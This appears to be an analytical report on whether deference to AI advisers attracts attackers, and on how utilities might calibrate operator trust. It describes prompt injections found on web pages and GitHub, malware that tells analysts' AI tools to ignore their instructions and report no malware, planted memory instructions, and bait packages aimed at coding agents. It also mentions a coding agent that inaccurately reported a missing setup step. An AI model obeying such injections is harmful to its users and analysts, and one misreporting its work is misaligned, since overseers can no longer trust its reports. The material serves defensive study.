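If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the sign used to pick targets must be 0.05 ÷ 0.0001, or 500, times as common among good targets as among all targets. Few signs are that informative. A mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has cancer as one who doesn't.

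Deference is hard to see from outside, so a control room that defers more to its AI adviser could become a better target without attracting attackers. An attacker who corrupts an adviser shared by several control rooms doesn't need to know which ones defer, because the attack reaches the deferential ones along with the careful ones. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, and points out that such attacks are conspicuous, which attracts defenders and rival attackers.

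Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money. A government that wants to damage an enemy's power grid doesn't have to make a profit, and it can spend months studying one utility. The argument therefore explains a lack of criminal attacks on AI advisers better than it would explain a lack of attacks by states.

Attackers can also be slow to change even when a better target exists. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams analyzed attacks that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers. When the same software on the same computer was attacked again, the later attack usually used the same flaw. Attacks on a new flaw outnumbered repeats only when more than two years had passed between the two attacks. The researchers argue that building a new attack costs money up front, which isn't worth spending while the old one still finds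 enough victims.

If attackers treat AI advisers the same way, they could go on stealing passwords for years after advisers became the better target. A few years without attacks on advisers would then be only weak evidence that deference doesn't attract attacks. The data cover mass attacks on ordinary computers, though, and AI that helps attackers write software may have made switching easier.

### Three attacks on trusted sources

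The hijackers and card thieves changed targets, but none of these studies is about a source of information that people relied on. Three well-known attacks involved such a source.

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing how fast they spun. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes how it meanwhile replayed normal readings to the plant's operators. The operators deferred to the readings on their screens while the centrifuges wore out. Outside estimates put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges.

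The attackers did the damage through the controllers, which they had already taken over, and used false readings on the screens to keep the operators from stepping in. They needed the operators only to do nothing, which in the terms used for automation bias is an omission error. A small antivirus company in Belarus, not the operators, discovered the program while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting.

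On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Traders and trading programs that scan the news deferred to the agency's name, and American share prices fell by about 1 percent within minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index by about $136 billion. Some of the sellers had probably never seen the message and were reacting to the falling prices, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how many people believed it.

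The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting Syrian President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. It gained worldwide publicity, but there is no public evidence that it made money from the fall. Agency staff had received a convincing fake email less than an hour before the hijacking. The hoax lasted only minutes because the agency's own reporters and the White House could both say it was false, and prices recovered almost at once.

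**SolarWinds.** In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Customers deferred to the company's digital signature, which showed that the update came from SolarWinds but not that it was safe. They had little choice, since few customers can inspect an update and standard security advice is to install updates promptly.

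About 18,000 customers received the tampered update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to break into, less than 1 percent of those customers. This is consistent with Herley's point about effort. The update spread by itself, but spying on each organization took work, so the attackers chose the ones they cared about.

The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first tampered updates went out. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account and traced the intrusion back to Orion. As with the Associated Press, the warning came from outside the trusted source. But almost nobody was in a position to check the update, unlike the claim about the president, which thousands of people could check at once.

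### Exploited trust and rising trust

The three attacks show that attackers exploit sources people trust. But the claim about deference predicts that attackers choose sources because trust in them has gone up, which the attacks don't show. Plant operators had relied on their instruments for decades before Stuxnet, and organizations had been installing signed updates for years before 2020, so neither case can show how attackers respond to a change in trust.

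The Associated Press hijacking comes closest to an example of attackers choosing a target because people had begun deferring to it more. Earlier that month, American regulators had said that companies could announce important news on social media, and the financial data company Bloomberg had added Twitter messages to the terminals that traders use. Wall Street was therefore probably deferring more to Twitter. But the hijackers, the Syrian Electronic Army, had already taken over accounts belonging to the BBC's weather service and the American broadcaster NPR, neither of which was much use for moving share prices. The group seems to have wanted publicity, and the market's reaction may have surprised it too.

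| Case | Attackers exploited a trusted source | Attackers changed targets | Rising trust was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors | No | Yes | No, hijacking became harder |
| Chip cards outside the US | No | Yes | No, counterfeiting became harder |
| Growth of online shopping | No | Unclear | No, though the target's value rose |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Unknown | No evidence |
| Associated Press | Yes | Probably not | The timing fits, but the motive doesn't |
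| SolarWinds | Yes | Unknown | No evidence |

Attackers also bypass trusted sources when they have a more direct route. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders took over the operators' computers and opened the breakers while the operators watched. The attackers cut power to more than 230,000 customers without having to persuade the operators of anything.

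This history gives a utility more reason to expect attacks on its AI adviser after it secures its logins and old controllers than after its operators start deferring to it more. Many utilities will probably make both changes within the same few years. If attacks on advisers then increase, utilities won't be able to tell from the increase alone which change caused it.

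## What attackers have done to AI advisers so far

Attackers have begun to target AI systems, but most published attempts are crude, and there is little evidence that they changed what anyone did. Ordinary break-ins still start mostly with flawed software, fake messages and stolen passwords.

### How ordinary break-ins begin

The best baseline is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), for which the telecommunications company pooled cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025, and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organizations in 145 countries. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives separate figures for finance and healthcare:

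| | All industries | Finance and insurance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a software flaw | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| Began with a fake message (phishing) | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| Began with stolen credentials | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Involved people at any stage | 62% | 65% | 54% |

The overall figures for how breaches began exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access. The last row counts breaches in which people unintentionally played a part, such as by falling for a trick.

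Stolen credentials had been the most common starting point a year earlier, at 22 percent. Some of the fall came about because Verizon began to count *pretexting*, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. Without that change, the newer figure would have been 16 percent. Attackers still used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, more than any other way in.

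Old software flaws are still useful to attackers too. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Verizon also looked at 991 listed flaws that attackers had tried to use in the past year. Nearly half came under attack almost every day, and 80 percent of those dated from before 2024. This fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that attackers tend to keep using the same flaw for years.

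### Whether Verizon would count a corrupted adviser

Suppose an attacker steals an engineer's login and alters a switching procedure. The AI adviser passes the altered step to an operator, who cuts power to a neighborhood. Verizon's definition of an incident would cover this, because it includes any event that compromises the integrity of information. But an incident is a breach only if someone unauthorized obtained data, and Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so they would not reflect the blackout.

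If the attacker had also copied files, the case would count as a breach, but the record would probably list a stolen login as the starting point and a server as the target. Verizon sorts targets into servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media. Its definition of a person includes the joke "No AI chatbots allowed", and no other category is meant for a deceived AI. The 31 and 13 percent figures therefore describe how attackers got in, and can't show how often they corrupted an adviser once inside.

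This is a missed opportunity, because Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15 to 45 percent in a year. Regular use is not the same as deference, but if deference attracts attackers, attacks on AI should have increased that year.

Verizon does have data on attackers who use AI as a tool. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shared information on 793 users it had caught seeking help with hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques they asked about for getting into a system, 44 percent involved phishing and 32 percent software flaws. Across all stages of an attack, fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques they asked about were rare.

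These attackers were using AI to lower the cost term in the expected-gain formula for attacks on people and old software. That could keep them attacking those targets for longer, even as AI advisers become more valuable targets. The effect may be small so far, since Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Google is one of two groups that have searched directly for prompt injections. In April 2026, it reported on scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software searched the pages for wording typical of injections, Google's Gemini model classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results. Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

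Google published the percentage but not the number of injections, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Most of the attempts were simple. Some were pranks that changed the AI's tone, others promoted a business, and a few tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and it did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, where attackers may behave differently.

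Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It reasons that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, that AI systems are more valuable targets now that they can do more, and that attackers can use AI to reduce the resources they need. This resembles the argument about deference, but here the targets become more valuable because of what AI systems can do themselves. For example, an AI that can delete files by itself is worth attacking even if nobody follows its advice.

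*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

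| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Some injections appear in more than one row. Most come from a website's own operator, and they usually target software that collects the site's content. An operator who hides a request for random numbers in a page is probably trying to spoil the data of whoever copies it. Other injections look playful, such as 1,463 requests for a story. Only 157 were attempts to make the AI run a harmful command.

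The promotional injections are the most relevant to advisers. In 48 of them, the writer tries to make hiring software favor a job candidate, which would be useful only if an employer relied on the software's assessment. In another 502, the writer demands a positive review. Both kinds are attempts to influence a decision through an AI that advises on it, although the stakes are far lower than in a control room.

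Many of the injections are also fairly old. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of 8,620 of the pages, and 66 percent already contained an injection. Changes in deference over that year therefore can't explain why most of these pages contain injections, although injections may still have become more common recently.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarize the page containing the injection. Small models followed the injection 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed it in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6 percent. In six trials, a model recognized the injection and still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so the rates could differ for an AI that can use tools or run commands.

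These low rates are also weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. Both scans looked for phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They would miss a plausible false diagnosis because it reads like any other information. In Pasquini and colleagues' telemetry experiment, such a diagnosis succeeded where ordinary injections failed.

### Attacks on agents that manage code

GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, is more attractive to attackers as a place for prompt injection than an ordinary web page. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and run tests. These agents read text that anyone with an account can post, and they often have credentials that let them change the project.

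In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an AI. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to an AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

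The attackers seem to have chosen their targets with some care. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that a project's own maintainers used for sorting, reviewing or testing. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied how the project worked. On the open web, by contrast, 54 standard wordings account for 95 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

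When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped all the attacks. This defense is easy to add, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who wrote the same text in plain view.

These attacks are better evidence that attackers want an agent's powers than that they want its influence over people. An agent that sorts bug reports and holds a project's credentials can do damage without anyone following its advice. Review agents are closer to advisers, since a maintainer may accept a change because the agent approved it. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo also found 47 hidden notes that recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment on those projects could forge such a note, and an agent might defer to it.

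Hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 pieces per million new bug reports and proposed changes. The fastest-growing part was projects' notes to their own agents, so the increase doesn't measure growth in attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that "prompt injection" covers a family of attacks, whose dangers depend on what the user asked the AI to do and on the system around it. The total doesn't show which of these attacks, if any, became more common.

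### Why attackers choose an AI

An attacker might target an AI because people defer to it, because it is easy to reach, or only because it blocks access to something else.

Only the first motive supports the claim that deference attracts attackers. The likeliest motives in three well-documented kinds of attack are:

| Attack | Likeliest reason for choosing the AI | Evidence for that reason |
|---|---|---|
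| Promotional instructions planted in assistants' memory | People act on its recommendations | The instructions ask the AI to trust or recommend a company |
| Malware that addresses analysts' AI tools | It stood in the way | Security companies' interpretation of text in the malware |
| Software packages written to appeal to coding agents | It was easy to reach | One security company's interpretation of the packages, plus two known uses |

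### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to influence visitors' AI assistants. Clicking one of these buttons opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. The companies had added a second request, telling the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them in future conversations. If the assistant complied, its advice could favor the company weeks later, when the visitor had forgotten about the button.

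Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in links sent by email. All the companies were legitimate businesses, including health and finance sites and a security company. Ready-made tools could add the buttons to a website, so the attack took almost no effort.

This is the clearest case of someone targeting an AI because people follow its advice. A company gains from being in an assistant's memory only if a customer acts on the assistant's recommendation. The motive is also easier to infer than usual, because the companies state what they want in the requests.

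It is less clear whether the attacks worked. Microsoft counted requests but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants complied or how many customers changed their minds. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviors no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot.

The case also doesn't show that rising deference led the companies to manipulate AI assistants. Businesses have manipulated search engines for years to appear higher in the results. As more customers used AI assistants, businesses would probably target those too, even if customers checked every answer as carefully as before. Microsoft's data can't separate the effect of more users from the effect of greater deference. There is also no sign that the companies stopped manipulating search engines, so this looks like an additional method rather than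 target substitution.

The same method could do more serious harm. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, and the assistant has a planted note praising a cryptocurrency platform. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website might trust strangers' comments there. An outsider could then exploit trust that a company had planted for its own advertising.

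### Malware that talks to the analyst's AI

Security analysts increasingly use AI to work out what a suspicious program does. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes what the security company believes was the first malware to carry a message meant for such an AI. Someone anonymously uploaded the malware in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. The message told the AI to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

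The attempt failed. Check Point's AI system flagged the file as malicious and detected a prompt injection in it. Parts of the program did not work, and Check Point thought the program looked like a test or an early experiment. The company inferred from the message that the author meant to evade AI detection, which seems reasonable. But nobody has shown that the author used the program against a real victim.

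A year later, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described a more developed example in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). The program steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers and gives an attacker remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with "high confidence" to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as a full disk or an expired session. The messages imitate the format that an AI analysis tool might use for its own instructions. SentinelLABS believes they are meant to make the AI doubt that it can continue, so that it stops early or refuses to analyze the file. The 2025 program was instead meant to make the AI wrongly report that the file was safe.

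SentinelLABS reached this conclusion by examining the program's code without running it, and does not report testing the messages on an AI tool. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, nevertheless describes the malware as causing AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis. That description comes from a summary the register labels as AI-generated. Anyone counting incidents from the register could therefore record the attack as a success, although SentinelLABS did not establish that it worked.

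In both programs, the AI was probably a target because it was an obstacle to the attack. Malware writers have long tried to defeat each new tool that analysts adopt, and Check Point compares these messages to the tricks that appeared after analysts began running suspicious files in isolated test environments. The attacker wants the victim's passwords and would gain just as much if the analyst had no AI.

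Deference still affects what the attacker gains. If the AI gives up and the analyst examines the file by hand, the attacker's messages achieve nothing and might even draw attention to the file. If the analyst instead moves on to the next file, they make an omission error. A company that lets AI dismiss files with no human review would be the easiest to fool.

Other malware has used similar tricks. SentinelLABS mentions malicious code called Hades, which opens with a fake instruction for AI tools, and a program called Shai-Hulud, whose leaked code contained text intended to stop Anthropic's coding tool from analyzing it. These cases suggest that several attackers now expect an AI to read their code, but they do not show how often the AI is fooled.

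### Packages that may have been bait for coding agents

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code downloaded from public libraries. AI coding agents do the same, and may choose a package with little or no human input. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026), a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, describes a malware campaign that may have exploited this. He calls the malware PromptMink.

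The campaign produced 60 packages, in more than 300 versions, over seven months. The attackers split them into two layers. The first layer was bait: its packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but they automatically brought in packages from the second layer, which stole passwords and other secrets. When the library removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day, and the bait packages stayed up and kept their reputation.

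Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real target, partly because there were so many packages and their descriptions advertised them so enthusiastically. He found two examples of the packages being used. In January 2026, an AI agent wrote on a discussion site for such agents that it had used one of the bait packages to create a cryptocurrency. In February, someone added the same package to an automated trading program, in a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The malware could then give the attackers access to the cryptocurrency wallets of the program's users.

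These examples show that AI agents encountered the bait, but they are weak evidence that the attackers designed it for agents. An attractive description also appeals to human programmers, and listing Claude as a co-author does not show whether the AI chose the package or a person asked for it. Pezo says that the packages have fooled AI agents more successfully than people, but two examples are too few to support that comparison, especially without a count of human victims. Elsewhere he writes more cautiously that agents "might have been" the real targets.

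If Pezo is right, this campaign would be the closest of the three to target substitution. He attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea that he says previously used fake job interviews to trick programmers into installing malicious packages. Switching from the programmer to the programmer's AI would keep the same goal and use most of the same skills, and research on crime suggests that determined offenders change targets in this way. But the group could easily be targeting both programmers and their AIs.

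Easy access is the most likely reason for such a move. Anyone can publish a package, and a coding agent searching for a particular function may find it without the attacker contacting anybody. Pezo also points out that attackers can test their bait before using it. A fake job interview might fail without the attacker ever learning why, but an attacker with access to the AI model the victim uses can keep rewriting a package's description until the model picks it.

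Deference would make the attack more valuable, because a programmer who checked each package might notice that it was new or that it brought in something suspicious. The two-layer design makes that check harder, because the package that the AI recommends contains working code and nothing malicious. An independent check would also have to cover everything that the package brings in.

### Control rooms, hospitals, banks and armed forces

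None of these accounts describes a corrupted adviser changing a decision in a control room, hospital, bank or armed force. The trading program that used a PromptMink package is the closest case in finance, but the AI helped write the software and did not recommend a trade. Microsoft's health and finance examples were attempts to promote websites, with no known effect on patients or investors.

That is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. Verizon calls information about incidents involving industrial control equipment "often sparse". It recorded almost 800 incidents at utilities and at mining, oil and gas companies, but had too little information about the control equipment for a detailed analysis. A utility might also record such an attack as operator error, and military and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep a successful one secret.

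Attackers also have simpler ways to attack a utility than through its AI adviser. In scans between June and October 2025, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems whose management pages anyone on the internet could reach. Utilities and energy companies often use such modems to connect sensors and remote sites. Some still have their default passwords, and others have well-known flaws that nobody has fixed. Attackers already take them over, mostly to disguise the source of attacks on other victims. A group trying to get into a utility's network might find one of these modems a far easier place to start than an AI adviser, however much the utility's operators deferred to the adviser.

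## Whether calibrated distrust protects the operator

Utilities have to decide how much their operators should trust an AI adviser before they know whether anyone will attack it. Trust calibrated to the adviser's record works well for ordinary mistakes but badly against an adversary, who can corrupt the few most important recommendations while barely changing the adviser's average accuracy. Calibrated distrust is meant to address this weakness by directing operators' checks to where a compromise would do the most harm, but it depends on operators checking well.

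### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the adviser in the fictional control room is right 95 percent of the time, and the operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time. An operator who only wants to be right as often as possible should follow every recommendation. Now suppose that, with probability *p*, an attacker controls the adviser and makes it wrong every time. An operator who always follows the adviser is then right 0.95 × (1 − *p*) of the time, which is still better than working alone unless *p* is above about 16 percent.

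The threshold rises as the adviser becomes more accurate. If the adviser were right 99 percent of the time, the operator should keep following it until the chance of compromise passed 19 percent.

But an attacker has no need to make the adviser wrong every time. Suppose one recommendation in 100 concerns a hospital's power supply. An attacker controls the adviser a fifth of the time and corrupts only the hospital recommendations:

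| Type of recommendation | Share of all recommendations | Adviser right | Operator alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| Hospital supply | 1% | 76% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 94.8% | 80% |

The adviser's overall accuracy has dropped by 0.2 percentage points. Over 1,000 recommendations, chance alone could easily change it by more than that, so an operator who relies on the overall record would keep following every recommendation. But on hospital decisions, the operator would now do better without the adviser.

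Keeping a separate record for hospital decisions would take a long time to help, because there are only ten of them in every 1,000. Deciding them without the AI would also be a poor remedy, since the operator would still get one in five wrong. The operator would do better to check each hospital recommendation against another source and follow it if that source supports it.

### A rule based on stakes

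Checks take time, so operators need a rule for when to make them. A check is worthwhile when:

chance of compromise × harm × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking

Here the chance of compromise is the chance that an attacker has corrupted this recommendation. Harm and cost must be in the same unit, so let one check cost 1. Suppose the chance of compromise is 0.5 percent and a check catches 60 percent of corrupted recommendations. If following a corrupted recommendation would do 500 units of harm, a check is worth 0.005 × 500 × 0.6 = 1.5, more than its cost of 1. If it would do 50 units of harm, a check is worth only 0.15, and the operator should skip it. A check breaks even at about 333 units of harm.

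The cost of checking should include good advice that the operator rejects because of the check. Suppose checking leads the operator to reject 2 percent of sound recommendations, and each rejection loses 20. That raises the cost from 1 to 1.4, so the check on the more harmful recommendation is only just worth making. If checking led the operator to reject 3 percent, it would cost more than it saved.

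A check can also catch ordinary mistakes, which the rule leaves out. In this example, an adviser that is wrong 5 percent of the time makes ten times as many ordinary mistakes as there are corrupted recommendations. If an ordinary mistake also did a harm of 50 and the check caught 60 percent of them, the check would be worth 1.5 for catching ordinary mistakes alone. Most ordinary mistakes are probably much less harmful than the ones an attacker would choose, so a utility would need to estimate the harm from each kind separately.

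The catch rate may be the least reliable number in the rule. An operator who checks advice against readings that the attacker has also falsified has a catch rate of zero, so no amount of potential harm justifies the check. Attackers may also adapt. In the CloudControl model, they switched to low-risk messages once the receiver started rejecting high-risk ones, and an attacker who knew the operator's threshold could stay below it. Occasional random checks below the threshold would make this riskier for the attacker.

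*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) addresses an early version of the same problem. An operator controls a drone whose reported location may be false, and occasionally confirms the location independently. The paper models this as a game against an attacker who feeds the drone false data, and uses the game to design rules for how the operator and the drone should work together.

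### How uncertain the chance of compromise is

The 0.5 percent in the example is invented, and a utility has little to replace it with. There is no published case of a corrupted adviser changing a decision in a control room, and the main breach statistics would not record one. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which changes what the rule recommends:

| Chance of compromise | Break-even harm | Check when the harm is 50? | Check when the harm is 500? |
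|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3,333 | No | No |
| 0.5% | 333 | No | Yes |
| 5% | 33 | Yes | Yes |

A utility can partly avoid the problem by working out how high the chance would have to be to justify a check. For a harm of 500, the threshold is 0.33 percent, and few people could say confidently whether the true chance is higher or lower. For a harm of 50,000, the threshold is about one in 30,000, and a security team might well agree that the true chance is higher without agreeing on a more exact figure. The uncertainty therefore matters most for decisions of middling importance.

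The chance also changes as evidence comes in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which an AI coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place, even though its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. After the first error, a supervisor would have to decide whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more carefully or let it continue.

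Suppose an error of this kind is ten times as common when an attacker controls the adviser as when the adviser is sound. Seeing one would raise the estimated chance of compromise from 0.5 percent to about 4.8 percent, and a harm of 50 would then be enough to justify a check. The factor of ten is also a guess, and probably too high, since the coding agent made both errors without any sign of an attacker.

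### Better judgment or less listening

Any attempt to change how operators treat advice should be judged by how much wrong advice they stop following and how much right advice they start rejecting. Suppose the adviser gives 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and the operator follows 80 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. If a general warning makes the operator follow a quarter less of everything, the operator now follows 60 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones, which avoids two mistakes but rejects 20 more right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

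That may be true of hospital decisions, but it's unlikely to be true of routine ones. An intervention that helped operators tell right advice from wrong would be much more useful, but such interventions are much rarer.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts, and leaving the answer implicit. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated numbers from pictures, answering each question before and after seeing the advice. The interventions made people follow wrong advice less often, but they generally didn't improve *appropriate reliance*, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

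In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 percent with a plain recommendation to 66.9 percent with a more detailed display. But people who saw more detail were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed the AI more often, which presumably raised their score because most of the advice was right. A utility that chose its display by that score could leave its operators more exposed to a compromised adviser.

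Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 7 studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, 5 a negative effect and 6 no clear effect. Approaches that helped included making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference, and neither did several kinds of explanation.

### Warnings, confidence scores and evidence

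A warning label is the cheapest intervention, but it may have no effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one with 186 medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two plausible diagnoses, then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

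The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The students hardly followed the advice to begin with, so the warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The result is also compatible with a warning that halved the odds of a change or one that more than doubled them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether a warning affects reliance on right and wrong advice differently.

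*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did separate the two. Google DeepMind researchers asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web for evidence, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this each group saw. They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, where its verdict was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

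| What people saw | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no AI |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no AI |

People who saw everything rejected correct advice least often, but wrong verdicts also misled them the most. Warnings in several places on the screen that the assistant could be mistaken didn't prevent this, and neither did the confidence score, which was fairly accurate and would have been low for all of these sentences. Showing only the evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

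A control room could apply this idea by having its adviser display the relevant line loads and procedures without a recommendation. Operators would lose some help, since people did better with a verdict when it was right. An attacker who had altered the procedures could still mislead them, because the false text would be part of the evidence. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the quotations did come from the web pages named.

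The evidence also stopped improving accuracy in a later round, after people had practiced and become better at the task. The full display, with verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall than people with no AI. A display that helps new operators may therefore need retesting once they have a year's experience.

Showing the adviser's track record is a more direct way to calibrate trust, but as described earlier, an attacker can leave the average almost unchanged. It may not work well even for ordinary mistakes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence in each answer worked better in that study, in contrast to Jain and colleagues' result.

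An attacker might control the confidence score as well. Most of these experiments use the AI's ordinary mistakes, and an uncompromised AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An attacker who has compromised the adviser could make it report high confidence in a false recommendation. They could also manipulate any safeguard the adviser runs, so a utility should prefer scores and warnings from a separate system.

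### Deciding first and stopping to think

Psychologists call interventions that interrupt quick acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. With an AI adviser, the simplest version makes operators record their own decision before they see the recommendation.

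Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong advice, although people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) points to work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and to alert fatigue among physicians.

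Deciding before seeing the advice isn't enough by itself. All of Jones and colleagues' participants did so, and many still gave up correct answers they had been sure of. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so people might have done even worse without deciding first. The main benefit for an operator may be that it reveals disagreements, which are a reason to consult another source before switching. There is less reason to check when the operator's answer matches the adviser's.

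Questions that make people examine the advice have worked better so far. In *Engaging with AI*, people who got reflective questions from the AI became more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice, a combination that general caution fails to produce. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a separate study in which questions designed to prompt reasoning made people better at spotting flawed claims. It also cites evidence that people reject more wrong answers when a language model provides its sources, though they then ask fewer follow-up questions.

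The result for sources seems to conflict with the finding that physicians followed wrong answers more often when the answers had citations. This may be because a source helps people who read it but misleads those who take its presence as proof. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. A utility might therefore get more from putting an independent reading next to each recommendation than from asking operators to be more careful.

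Reflective questions have the same weakness as confidence scores if the adviser writes them. An attacker who controlled the adviser could have it ask about everything except the corrupted step. A fixed list of questions written by the utility would be less relevant to each decision but harder to manipulate.

### Feedback and training

Feedback is worth providing, since participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned to discount a bad adviser only when they received it. But because feedback arrives after the operator has acted, it can protect only against corrupted recommendations that come after the first, which may be the only one an attacker needs. Feedback may also be misleading in a control room. If an operator follows bad advice and the grid happens to stay up, the adviser appears to have been right.

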